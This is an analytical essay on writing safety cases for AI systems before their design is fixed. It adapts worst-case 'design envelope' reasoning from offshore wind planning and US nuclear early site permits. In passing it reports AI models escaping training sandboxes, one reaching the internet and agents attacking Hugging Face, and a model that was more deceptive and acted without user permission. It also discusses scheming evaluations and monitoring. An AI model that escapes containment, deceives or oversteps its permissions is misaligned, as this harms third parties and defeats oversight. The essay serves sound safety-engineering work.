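# Safety cases for AI systems whose configuration is fixed only after assessment

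## What is a safety case, and why write one before the system is settled?

A safety case is an organised set of reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and aviation, rail, offshore oil and defence later followed. Such industries had mostly relied on compliance with fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could follow every rule without examining its own system as a whole. A safety case requires the developer to argue that the system is safe. A reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument, and a regulator or a board of directors uses it to decide whether to allow construction, grant a licence or approve a release.

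In 2024 the idea reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems companies build on them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: that an AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, that it reliably behaves as intended, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) set out what a safety case should contain and how a company or regulator might review it. The same year, the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) began sketching safety cases for models more advanced than any in existence. Makers of self-driving cars were already using safety cases, but the discussion about frontier AI starts from these texts.

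Both 2024 papers use the release of a model as their main example. By then the system is finished. Developers make many decisions earlier, while the architecture, the training or the software around the model is still undecided, and it is much less obvious what a safety case would be about at that stage.

### Four parts and one named system

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective states what "safe enough" means. In their worked example, the risk is unacceptable once the system's probability of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million per year. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1 per cent over the whole period of deployment, for catastrophes of roughly similar size, so neither number is a settled standard. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence for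 the smallest claims includes test results, reports from red teams (people who try to make the system fail or misbehave) and forecasts of how far the system might improve after release. The scope is the range of conditions under which all of this holds. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

The scope is the difficult part of a safety case for an unsettled system, because it should, according to Buhl and colleagues, include a detailed specification. Their example describes a network with a trillion parameters. Its pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, takes 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations on web text, and further training with human feedback follows. Anyone with a free account can use the model over the internet, and an AI assistant monitors usage and reports suspected violations to a member of staff. Buhl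 and colleagues offer this as a sketch and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

This much detail is needed because test results for one system may not apply to another. Suppose the developer in the example tests whether the model can carry out a damaging cyberattack, and the model fails. The developer then gives the same model a terminal for running code and ten times the computing budget for each task. The result is still true of the model as tested, but it no longer supports the claim about the system on offer, because the model now has tools and computing power it lacked during the test. If the developer also swaps in the weights from a later training run, the result is even less relevant. Anyone who argues from test results needs to either specify the system or explain why the results apply to other systems.

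Buhl and colleagues do allow for some change to the system. Their example includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software. The buffer also covers further training, measured against a tenth of the pre-training computation. Once the system improves beyond what the buffer covers, the developer has to write a new case.

### What makes up a configuration

The configuration of an AI system is everything that determines how it behaves in use. A developer settles it in layers, and usually in something like this order:

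| Layer | What belongs to it | When the developer usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Type and size of the neural network | Before the main training run |
| Pre-training | Data, training objective, amount of computation | Mostly before the run, with adjustments during it |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning on examples; reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards | After pre-training, often several times over on one base model |
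| Weights | The numbers that training produces | When training stops, and again after every further round |
| Deployment stack | Tools, permissions, agent software, computing budget, safeguards, user access | Close to release, and repeatedly afterwards |

The bottom row is the least stable and can matter as much as the others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes agents and multi-agent systems in its definition of frontier AI, and treats the frontier as something that changes with tools, permissions and operating environments. Clymer and colleagues assess a still wider "macrosystem" that includes the models, the ordinary software and the people, down to the contractors who review flagged outputs.

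No single organisation controls every layer of an AI system. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may change the model without notice. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that this undermines the assumption in older safety cases that the owner can freeze the configuration after certification.

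Developers do not always make clear how much of a system's configuration they have assessed, even when the system already exists, and doing so is no easier when it is still being designed. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the document. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they report that they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the agent software, long-term memory, tools and guardrails around it, or whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

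### Reasons to assess early, and reasons to wait

Training can itself do harm. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a member of staff began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with tighter security, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A safety case written for that model's release would have come too late to prevent the breach. But a developer knows a good deal about the training environment in advance, even when it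 cannot predict the weights. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more heavily on isolation and monitoring during training because it is less certain of the model's alignment at that stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

Finding weaknesses late is expensive, which is another reason to write a safety case early. By the time a developer can test a finished model, it has already spent the budget and used the computing capacity, and any safeguards added then are an extra expense. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI afterwards raised the security requirements for its research environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier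 AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes substantial engineering work, significant costs and delays, and many workloads on hold until engineers could move them to upgraded environments. The wider monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computation it covered. It doesn't follow that an earlier assessment would have found the same weaknesses for less money.

A third reason to write a safety case early is that the supplier of a general-purpose model never sees most of the systems customers build with it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, find that customers would benefit from a component safety case, which covers the model alone and which they could use in the safety argument for their own product. Frontier developers do not currently supply these. To be useful, such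 a case would have to hold for products whose tools, permissions and users the supplier does not know when writing it.

The argument for waiting is that evidence about the actual system is better than evidence about related systems. Engineers can predict much of an aircraft's behaviour from the drawings, but AI developers, as Lee and colleagues put it, discover capabilities after training. For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests of the trained model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and pressed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Anyone who had argued beforehand from the predecessor's record would have got the direction of change wrong. AISI concedes in relation to its own sketches that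 writing a case now for a much more advanced model requires assuming the results of future experiments or the arrival of methods that nobody has yet developed.

A developer can do some of both. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. This provides evidence before the large run begins, but someone still has to argue that evidence from smaller runs applies to the large one. The GPT-6.1 episode is a reason to be careful with that argument, but not to skip the early assessment, since the decision to train comes early whether or not anyone has written down why it is safe.

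### The objection from York

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, think that the AI literature uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the method. Their main complaint is about timing. Safety engineers start the case when development starts and maintain it until the system goes out of service, whereas Clymer and colleagues "specifically focus on deployment decisions" and mention training only as a possible extension. Feakins and colleagues think this leads to an argument that a system is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at the end. Aerospace engineers instead rely on design decisions throughout development that reduce the chance of harm, and testing is one step among many.

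They also argue that if AI safety cases use none of the techniques that other industries rely on, the 2024 papers can't justify them by pointing to their use in those industries. This seems right, although Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, even if practitioners mostly believe they do.

Some of the other complaints are about how safety cases are written. In one template from AISI researchers, a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues recommend writing "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside safety cases, but the British Ministry of Defence had considered risk cases and rejected them. The York authors also find the focus on catastrophe hard to apply consistently. They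 ask whether a subtly wrong goal learned by a model becomes a hazard only once the damage would run to billions of dollars.

They propose following the usual steps of safety engineering instead: identify the hazards, remove those that design can remove, reduce the rest, and record who accepts the remaining risk. Their example covers two hazardous events, a model deceiving its developers about its aims and a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set out controls for each event during development, at deployment and afterwards.

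The criticism is fairer about emphasis than about intention. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers build the case gradually from the design stage, and AISI's 2024 definition covers a "training or deployment context". The York paper acknowledges Buhl and colleagues' recommendation and rightly calls it brief. Its objection to separate cases for separate stages, such as the "pretraining safety case" it finds in *Safety Cases*, an AISI paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, is weaker. The concern is that the split hides how decisions at one stage affect the next. But OpenAI now divides its work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances and different protections in each, so some division of the argument looks hard to avoid there. The developer can be asked to state in each later argument what it takes over from the earlier ones.

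Starting early does not solve the problem of an unsettled design, because a team that begins its hazard analysis on the first day may still analyse only the one system it expects to build.

### Three situations that look alike

The most familiar of the three is a safety case that its authors keep updating while the system is in use. Lee and colleagues propose software that would feed test and monitoring results into the case as they arrive, and Buhl and colleagues want developers to track, for instance, whether a safeguard's real success rate matches the estimate in the case. Each revision covers the system as it is that day. This is sensible for a product whose model may change without warning, but it doesn't help someone who must decide today whether to begin.

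The situation is different when a system is approved with planned later changes. The developer has already built and tested the system, and describes in advance which changes it plans to make and how it will show that the approval still holds after each one. The reviewer is accepting future versions of a system that already exists. The buffer in Buhl and colleagues' example is a modest form of this.

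The following sections cover systems whose design has not yet been chosen. The most similar case is an approved system with planned changes. At the time of assessment, there are several candidate configurations and no final system to test. The developer may still be choosing between two architectures, for example, or deciding whether the model will be able to run code. The developer would have to make a safety argument that covers all the candidates at once, by stating limits that they all fall within and later checking the final system against those limits. AISI's sketches do not do this. They are based on guesses about the details of a future system, are meant to find gaps in research, and are not used to approve projects. No published AI safety case appears to state such limits explicitly.

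Google DeepMind does something similar, but without the limits. According to the external reviewers, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro sets alert thresholds some way below the capability levels that worry the company. If a model stays under an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing will also stay under the corresponding capability level. The reviewers object that some of the relevant abilities, such as situational awareness, are useful in a product, so the developer will be working to increase them. They want the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

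## How can a worst case over several possible designs stand in for the final one?

A developer that has not yet chosen a design can still set limits on it. It might cap the system at a million actions a month, or rule out any access to customers' payment systems. A design envelope is a set of such limits, wide enough to contain every candidate configuration. If the system would be safe enough at the least favourable point in the envelope, it will be safe enough at any other point in it. The conformity check is the later comparison of the final system with these limits.

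British planners have for years assessed wind farms on the worst case over several possible designs, and American nuclear regulators can assess a site before anyone has chosen a reactor. For AI, Buhl and colleagues propose something fairly close, asking developers to list which changes to a system the safety case covers and which would require an updated case. The four premises below are a reconstruction of how the argument works in wind farm planning and nuclear regulation. No AI company or regulator appears to have adopted them.

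### Four premises

The assessors describe each candidate by its parameters, which might include the number of actions it takes, the tools it can use and the share of harmful actions that monitoring stops. The least favourable value that the envelope allows for a parameter is its bounding value. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The parameters capture everything about the system and its setting that matters for the risk.
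2. The envelope contains every candidate configuration.
3. The risk is tolerable everywhere in the envelope.
4. The final system lies inside the envelope.

It follows that the risk of the final system is tolerable. In symbols, let *E* be the envelope, *R(c)* the risk of a configuration *c*, and *T* the highest risk that the developer or regulator will tolerate:

If max<sub>*c* ∈ *E*</sub> *R(c)* ≤ *T*, then *R(f)* ≤ *T* for every configuration *f* in *E*.

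The formula is true by definition, because no member of a set can exceed the largest, so any dispute must be about the premises. *Design Flexibility in ORE Development/Consenting and Planning* (2025), a study of offshore wind that engineering consultants wrote for the Marine Institute, an Irish research agency, makes the same inference: if a project would have no significant impact in its realistic worst case, a significant impact is unlikely in any other case.

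The conclusion holds once someone has shown that the final system lies inside the envelope, even if other candidates lie outside it. At the time of the assessment, however, there is no final system to check, so the only reason to expect it to lie inside is that the envelope contains every design the developer might still choose.

### How the premises can fail

If the parameters leave out something that matters, such as whether an AI agent keeps a memory between tasks, two agents can have the same value for every parameter but very different risks. The riskier one passes the conformity check without any warning, because the check covers only the listed parameters.

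Some evidence from aviation suggests that hazards missed in the safety requirements do more damage than faulty checks. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to requirements that failed to deal with some hazard. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. Aviation learned how to verify its systems over decades and at great expense. Bloomfield and Rushby expect verification to be difficult for AI as well, because engineers do not know well enough how a trained model works in any particular instance.

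They also point out that safety belongs to a system in its environment. The American aviation regulator, for example, certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but not software separately. The parameters must therefore cover the users, the connected systems and whatever else surrounds the model. A supplier that cannot know how customers will use its model has to set limits on these conditions too, or make a narrower claim.

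The list can be short if it contains the right quantities. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the protection envelopes of nuclear plants, which constrain pressure, temperature, neutron flux and flow so that operators do not need detailed measurements from inside the core. These envelopes limit a running plant rather than a choice of designs, but they show that limits on a few quantities can replace detailed measurements of a complicated interior. Similarly, the developers of the North Irish Sea Array, a planned Irish wind farm, described their turbines by number and physical size instead of generating capacity, because a turbine's capacity can now vary with conditions at the site. The effect on birds depends on the length and height of the blades.

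Leaving a candidate design out of the envelope is usually less serious than leaving out a parameter. If the developer picks an omitted design, the conformity check should reveal it, and the developer then has to change the design or justify it separately, which takes time. The omission becomes a safety problem if the check is poor, or if the developer has spent so much by then that it goes ahead anyway.

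The risk may also be too high in one part of the envelope. If the assessors notice this, the developer can redraw the limits to exclude that part. If they miss it, a dangerous design can satisfy every limit.

Finally, the system may end up outside the envelope because nothing obliged the developer to stay inside it. An English court dealt with this problem in 1999, in a case about a proposed business park in Rochdale (Keenan and Fortune, 2015, *Use of the Rochdale Envelope Principle for Tidal Energy Projects*). The local authority had granted outline permission after an environmental assessment of an illustrative masterplan. The permission did not require the developer to follow that plan, so the developer could have built something very different, whose effects nobody had properly assessed. The court threw the permission out. In a second case, in 2000, conditions tied the permission to the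 parameters in the assessment, and the court let it stand. Planners now call the method the Rochdale envelope.

The Planning Inspectorate's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects* (2018), which advises developers in England and Wales, states that the consent must not allow the project to extend beyond the parameters that the developer requested and assessed. An AI company that assessed an envelope but did not commit to staying within it would have the same problem as the first Rochdale scheme.

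### An example with three candidates

Suppose a company has three candidates for an AI agent that will maintain its customers' servers. For each candidate, the company estimates how many actions the agent would take in a month, the chance that an action would cause serious harm if nothing stopped it, and the share of harmful actions that the safeguards would fail to stop. Multiplying these estimates gives the expected number of serious incidents per month.

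| Candidate | Actions per month | Chance of harm per action | Share not stopped | Expected serious incidents per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 1 per million | 10% | 0.1 |
| B | 200,000 | 4 per million | 5% | 0.04 |
| C | 500,000 | 2 per million | 20% | 0.2 |
| Worst values combined | 1,000,000 | 4 per million | 20% | 0.8 |

The multiplication is valid only if the company has measured how well its safeguards catch harmful actions in particular, since these may be harder to catch than ordinary mistakes.

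C is the worst of the three candidates, with one serious incident every five months on average. The bottom row is a composite worst case that nobody is proposing to build. It combines A's workload, B's chance of harm and C's safeguards, and its rate of serious incidents is four times C's.

If the company tolerates one serious incident a month, the composite is sufficient because it comes to only 0.8. Any design within the three limits therefore passes, including designs nobody has thought of yet. If the engineers later settle on 900,000 actions a month, a chance of harm of 3 per million actions and safeguards that miss 15 per cent, the result is about 0.4 incidents a month, which the existing argument covers.

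At a tolerance of 0.5, the composite fails even though each real candidate would pass comfortably. It fails because the three limits, taken separately, are too loose to prove that every design within them is acceptable.

The company could then drop the envelope and seek approval of A, B and C by name. The highest risk would be 0.2, but any fourth design would need a new assessment. Or it could tighten one of the limits. If the limit allowed safeguards to miss no more than 12.5 per cent of harmful actions, the composite would fall to exactly 0.5, but the company could not use C until C's safeguards improved.

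The company could also add a joint limit on several parameters together. Multiplying the number of actions by the chance of harm gives the number of harmful actions the agent would attempt in a month, which is 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for C. If the envelope allows at most one such attempt a month, and the safeguards miss up to 20 per cent, the worst case is 0.2 harmful actions a month getting through, the same as for C. The company needs a reason to think it can keep to this limit, such as a firm rule that a more error-prone model gets less work.

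Joint limits can defeat the purpose of assessing designs in advance. For example, the company could define its envelope as every design for which the three figures multiply to 0.5 or less. The logic would be sound, but the company would have learned nothing in advance, because it would still have to estimate the whole risk once the system existed.

### When the worst case lies in the middle

In the example, the risk rises whenever any of the three figures rises, so the worst combination has all three at the top of their ranges. Because the relationship is monotonic, as mathematicians call it, assessors need to test only that combination.

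But a developer chooses the chance of harm only indirectly, by choosing a model, and that chance depends on what the model can do. Suppose it is 1 per million for a low-capability model, 6 per million for a medium-capability model and 2 per million for a high-capability model. This pattern is plausible because a weak model may fail at the task before it can damage anything, while a better one gets as far as changing a live server but misses the warning signs, and the best one notices them and stops.

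A company that tested only the weakest and strongest models would take 2 per million as its bounding value. With a million actions a month and safeguards that miss 20 per cent, it would calculate 0.4 incidents a month and conclude that any model in the range was acceptable at a tolerance of 0.5. The middle model would actually cause 1.2 incidents a month, which exceeds even a tolerance of 1.0.

With physical dimensions, too, the worst case can come from a design in the middle of the range. The planners of Neart na Gaoithe, a Scottish wind farm, considered four turbines between 3.6 and 7 megawatts. According to figures in the Marine Institute report, the minimum distance between turbines was about 480 metres for the smallest model and 656 metres for the largest, but only 450 metres for the second smallest. Checking only the smallest and largest turbines would have missed the tightest layout,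 but the planners listed all four.

How much testing is enough depends on what the assessors know about how the risk changes with the design's parameters. If the risk always rises with each parameter, they need to test only one combination of extremes, with every parameter at its highest value. If a parameter can raise or lower the risk depending on the values of the others, they may have to test every combination of extremes, and ten parameters have 1,024. If the risk can peak inside a parameter's range, testing only the extremes will not find that peak.

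Tests at intermediate points help, but the assessors still have to account for the risk between those points. Suppose they score capability from 0 to 100 and test a model at every tenth point. If they have good reason to believe that the chance of harm never changes by more than 0.2 per million for each one-point change in capability, the risk between two tests can be at most 1 per million above the higher of the two results, and they can add that amount as a margin. Without a limit on how quickly the risk can change, the tests establish only what happens at the points tested. It is unclear whether anyone could justify such a limit for an AI system, since new abilities sometimes surprise the people who trained the model.

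### Different hazards, different worst cases

When a project could cause more than one kind of harm, there may be no single worst design. The planners of Inch Cape, another Scottish wind farm, were choosing between 72 smaller turbines and 40 larger ones. The 72 turbines were the worst case for ships, because there would be more structures to hit. The 40 turbines were the worst case for the view from the coast, because they were taller. They were also worse for gannets and kittiwakes, two of the three kinds of bird at serious risk of collision. The worst case for the local economy was the smallest project being considered, 560 megawatts, because it would bring the least benefit. An assessor who used the 72 turbines as the worst case for every kind of harm would have underestimated the risk to gannets.

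The comparison for birds had the opposite result at Hollandse Kust Noord, a Dutch wind farm, where 95 turbines of 8 megawatts were worse for birds and bats than 76 of 10 megawatts. The larger turbines were worse for underwater life, because driving their foundations into the seabed would take up to three times as much energy. So it isn't safe to assume that similar projects share the same worst case, even for the same hazard.

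Planners deal with this by drawing up a separate envelope for each receptor, their word for anything the project might affect. They drop the parameters that make no difference to that receptor, such as blade height for porpoises, and look for the worst combination of the rest. The combination has to be one that could actually be built. For example, both versions of Hollandse Kust Noord would have a capacity of 760 megawatts, but combining the larger number of turbines with the larger turbine size would give 950 megawatts, a quarter more than either.

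The same problem comes up in *Project Design Envelope and Maximum-Case Scenario*, from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which reviews offshore wind farms in American federal waters. Atlantic Shores South consists of two projects, one of which may have 105 to 136 turbines and the other 64 to 95. The two maximums add up to 231, but the developer may build no more than 200, because 31 of the positions lie in an area that either project could use. An assessment based on the separate maximums would have counted those positions twice.

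Assessing each hazard in a separate envelope can miss their combined effect. The Planning Inspectorate warns that effects which are insignificant on their own can become significant together, as when noise and air pollution affect the same animals. If a developer has an overall limit on risk, it has to show that all the hazards together stay below that limit. It can do this by adding up the worst cases for each hazard. The total is cautious because the worst cases may belong to designs that exclude each other. But it is no longer cautious if one hazard makes another more likely, and assessors then have to consider the two together.

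An AI developer could easily face the same choice if it has not decided whether to offer a model to the public with few tools or only to its own engineers with wide permissions. The public version might carry more risk of misuse by strangers, and the internal version more risk of damage from the model's own errors. The developer would then need two worst cases, one for each hazard.

The UK government's *National Policy Statement for renewable energy infrastructure (EN-3), 2025*, which came into force on 6 January 2026, now includes the method in national planning policy for England and Wales. If some details are undecided, the government expects applicants to explain which ones and why. Applicants must then assess, to the best of their knowledge, the likely worst-case effects of the project as they may build it.

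Wind farm planning is a good precedent for the logic of the argument but a weaker one for the evidence. Planners can work out much of a wind farm's effect from its dimensions, and nobody can do the same for an AI system. Planners also look mainly at likely effects, and an authority may approve a project despite some harm. A safety case has to show that the risk is tolerable, and that may include the risk of a rare catastrophe.

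### Allowing for a final system outside the envelope

When the assessors write the argument, they cannot be certain that the final system will lie inside the envelope, or that the conformity check would notice if it did not. They can put both doubts into the calculation. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in a year is at most 1 in 10,000 for any system inside the envelope. Suppose also that there is a 2 per cent chance that the final system will lie outside, a 10 per cent chance that the check will miss this, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if the company then deploys the system. These figures are imaginary too. The total is:

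1/10,000 + (2% × 10% × 5%) = 1/10,000 + 1/10,000 = 2/10,000

The calculation assumes that the company does not deploy a system if the check shows that it is outside the limits. The company has to bring the system back within the limits or assess it separately. If it deployed such systems anyway, at the same 5 per cent risk, the 10 per cent would no longer apply and the total would be 11 in 10,000.

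Half of the risk in the example comes from the unlikely event that the system is outside the envelope and nobody notices. If the company made the limit inside the envelope ten times stricter, the total would fall only to 1.1 in 10,000. To get much lower, it would have to improve the conformity check or make the design less likely to drift outside the envelope.

The requirement becomes severe when the tolerance is very low. If the limit were one in ten million per year, the check in this calculation could miss at most one deviation in 10,000, even if the risk inside the envelope were zero.

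The 10 per cent figure also assumes that the check covers every kind of deviation. If half of the deviations were in something not among the parameters, the check would miss all of them. Its overall miss rate would rise to 55 per cent, and the total risk to 6.5 in 10,000. The 5 per cent figure should be the risk from deviations that the check misses, which may be worse than average, especially if a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

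Engineers already make some claims of this sort. *Safe AI* (2022) mentions uncertainty quantification, a method for certifying that a physical system will, with high probability, stay below a safety threshold. That method starts from a given system, whereas here the company also has to estimate how likely it is to build something other than what it assessed. There is no public record of how often AI developers keep to their envelopes, so the 2 per cent would be a judgement. The calculation is still useful for finding which judgements matter most.

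### Are worst cases too pessimistic to be useful?

A composite worst case, which combines the worst values from several designs, often overstates the risk. In the example with three candidates, it quadrupled the estimated risk and, at a tolerance of 0.5, ruled out three acceptable designs. Keenan and Fortune found that regulators worry about this too. They want to be sure that the real project will do no more harm than the assessment predicted, but combining worst cases into a "highly unrealistic" scenario makes it hard for anyone to give sensible advice.

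Assessing the worst case may put other developers at a disadvantage, as it has among British wind farms. Developers rarely build as many turbines as they have consent for, because fewer, larger turbines are enough. The difference between the assessed harm and the harm from the finished wind farm is called headroom. The Crown Estate's *Headroom in Cumulative Offshore Windfarm Impacts for Seabirds* (2021) explains that in England, when the next developer adds up the effects of all the wind farms in the area, it generally has to use the worst case for each of the others, even after their owners have built something less harmful. The total may then overestimate the number of birds killed, and the new project may face extra costs, delay or refusal. A company that divided a fixed amount of tolerable risk among several AI products would have the same problem if it never replaced its early estimates.

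The pessimistic assumptions are needed only while the design is open, so they can be replaced once it is settled. In Scotland, the consent fixes the final parameters when the developer submits its detailed plans, and later projects can use those figures. The developer of two English wind farms, East Anglia ONE North and East Anglia TWO, agreed to report when construction was complete and to give up the right to build anything further.

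A narrower envelope is less pessimistic, but it may exclude designs the developer later wants to use. The offshore turbines connected in France in 2023 had an average capacity of 7.3 megawatts, compared with 9.7 megawatts across Europe, because their permits were more than ten years old and did not allow larger turbines. Irish developers have complained that the planning authority allows them too little flexibility, which makes it more likely that they will need to change their consents later. How wide to draw the envelope depends on how much the developer values the freedom to change the design, since a wider envelope gives a higher risk estimate than one particular design would.

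Assessors can at least show how pessimistic their worst case is. At Inch Cape, builders would have needed the most powerful hammer blows for up to 20 per cent of the site. The assessors calculated the effect on marine mammals as if the whole site would need them, said this was not credible, and presented the most likely scenario alongside it. Readers can compare the two to see how much of the predicted harm comes from the cautious assumption.

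The objection is a good reason to avoid composites that nobody could build, and to replace worst-case figures once better ones exist. It is a much weaker reason to do without an envelope. Using the most likely design instead gives a lower figure, but that figure applies only if the developer builds that design.

Pessimism that comes from ignorance is harder to deal with. For some AI hazards, the assessors may have no good reason to rule out a very high chance of harm, and then no design will pass. Joint limits address only how the figures combine, so they do not help here. The developer can narrow the envelope by restricting what the system can reach or do, or run experiments that justify a lower bounding value. If neither is possible, the developer does not yet have a safety case for going ahead.

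## How does nuclear licensing assess a site before the reactor is chosen?

In the United States, a power company can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve a site for a nuclear plant before it has chosen a reactor. The application contains a plant parameter envelope in place of a design. This is a set of limits on such things as the height of the buildings, the amount of cooling water and the release of radioactivity. If the NRC finds the site acceptable for a plant at those limits, it grants an early site permit. When the company later chooses a reactor, it has to show that the reactor is within these limits.

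The envelope is legally binding, but it covers only part of what a safety case would. The permit settles whether the site is suitable and how a plant would affect its surroundings. The NRC reviews the reactor's safety later, based on its actual design. Design acceptance criteria, another US regulatory tool, come closer to approving a reactor before its design is finished.

### Origins of the envelope

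The NRC used to review a reactor and its site together. *Summary Overview of Content Guidance for Early Site Permit Applications* (Hicks, 2020) explains that companies had to spend large sums long before they knew whether the site was acceptable. In 1989 the NRC created the early site permit to separate the two reviews. Applicants still had to provide some information about the plant, since nobody can judge whether a river could cool a power station without knowing how much water the station needs.

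The Department of Energy started a project to try out the new permit, and its contractors began work on an envelope in 1991. Tipton (1992), of the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, an industry body, sent the NRC a draft. The engineers had taken four reactor designs and listed, under 29 headings, the ways a plant and its site affect each other. A plant must not need more water or other resources than the site can supply. It must withstand the site's hazards, including the strongest earthquake the site might have. The heat and waste it discharges must stay within what the site can accept and the law allows. The engineers left out details that a designer could adapt to almost any site, as well as conditions that vary so much that each site would need its own analysis.

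Their rules for choosing the numbers were less cautious than one might expect. They always used the figure in the industry's requirements document if there was one, and they chose a vendor's figure over an engineering estimate when the two differed. They added no systematic safety factor, although rounding up usually left some margin. An envelope built this way covers the candidate reactors only if the published figures are right.

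Companies did not use the method in an application until 2003. The NRC granted four early site permits between 2007 and 2009. According to the *Industry Guideline for Developing a Plant Parameter Envelope* (2010) from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's trade association, the permits for Clinton, Grand Gulf and North Anna used an envelope, and the one for Vogtle named a specific reactor.

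### From vendors' figures to bounding values

The company begins by asking reactor vendors for their figures and entering them in a worksheet. NEI's *Overview and Practical Application of the Plant Parameters Envelope (PPE) Approach* (2002), a presentation to the NRC's staff, includes extracts from one applicant's worksheet for six designs:

| Parameter | ABWR | AP-1000 | IRIS | GT-MHR | PBMR | ACR-700 | Bounding value |
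|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of tallest main building (feet) | 124 | 234 | 105 | 82 | 134 | 197 | 234 |
| Height of fan-driven cooling tower (feet) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| Snow the roof can carry (pounds per square foot) | 50 | 75 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The applicant used the largest figure for building height, 234 feet (71 metres), because the environmental report had to assess how the plant would look and the tallest building would be the most visible. For the cooling tower, it added a five-foot margin to the largest figure.

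Each design's snow figure is the maximum load the plant can withstand, so the bounding value is the lowest of the six. If the heaviest snow expected at the site weighs 30 pounds per square foot, all six designs are suitable. At 80 pounds none is, and the company would have to solve the problem when it licensed the reactor. At 70 pounds the site would fail the comparison with the envelope, even though the AP-1000 and IRIS could carry the load.

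Another applicant considered only four of the designs. It left out the AP-1000, so its bounding value for building height fell to 197 feet. That made the plant in its application less conspicuous, but the AP-1000 would no longer fit within that height.

The application contains the bounding values, but not the worksheet behind them, and measurements of the real site, including its geology and weather. The regulator does not check whether the bounding values match any particular reactor. Travers (2003) explained in *Early Site Permit (ESP) Application Readiness*, a paper for the NRC's commissioners, that the staff would check whether the values were reasonable and detailed enough for the review. The staff also expected applicants to identify any margins. A permit would not approve the site for a specific plant or type of plant. The company would bear the risk that the reactor it chose fell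 outside the envelope.

### A dispute about accidents

Before the first applications arrived, NEI and the NRC's staff disagreed about how much of the accident analysis could wait until the company had chosen a reactor. The radiation dose that people near a plant would receive in an accident depends on how much radioactive material escapes and how much the air dilutes it. NEI wanted the permit to settle only the dilution, which depends largely on the site, and to leave the amount released for later.

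The staff refused because the regulations limit the dose itself, and the dilution alone is not enough to calculate a dose. A person at the boundary of the exclusion area, the controlled land around the reactor, must not receive more than 25 rem in any two hours. The dilution also depends partly on the plant, because buildings disturb the wind and the plant's layout determines how close a release could be to the boundary. Travers reported that applicants would therefore have to supply bounding figures for the release as well.

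The NRC could postpone comparing severe accident mitigation alternatives, which are extra measures that might make the worst accidents rarer or less harmful, if the applicant had no detailed design. The comparison requires such a design and an estimate of its risks. The applicant still had to describe the effects of a severe accident at the site.

The staff let companies postpone decisions about how to improve the plant, but not estimates of the harm it could do. This distinction seems sensible for unsettled designs in general. An AI developer could similarly postpone choosing its monitoring software, but it would have no claim to make about risk without some upper limit on the harm that could get past the monitoring.

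As with the wind farms, the worst case can differ from one impact to another. The tallest building is worst for the view, but a low release point may be worse than a high one for airborne radioactivity.

### What stays settled

Part 52 of the NRC's regulations, *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants*, sets the rules for early site permits. A permit must state the site's characteristics, the design parameters (the assumed features of a reactor that the company might build) and any conditions. It lasts 10 to 20 years, and the holder can apply to renew it.

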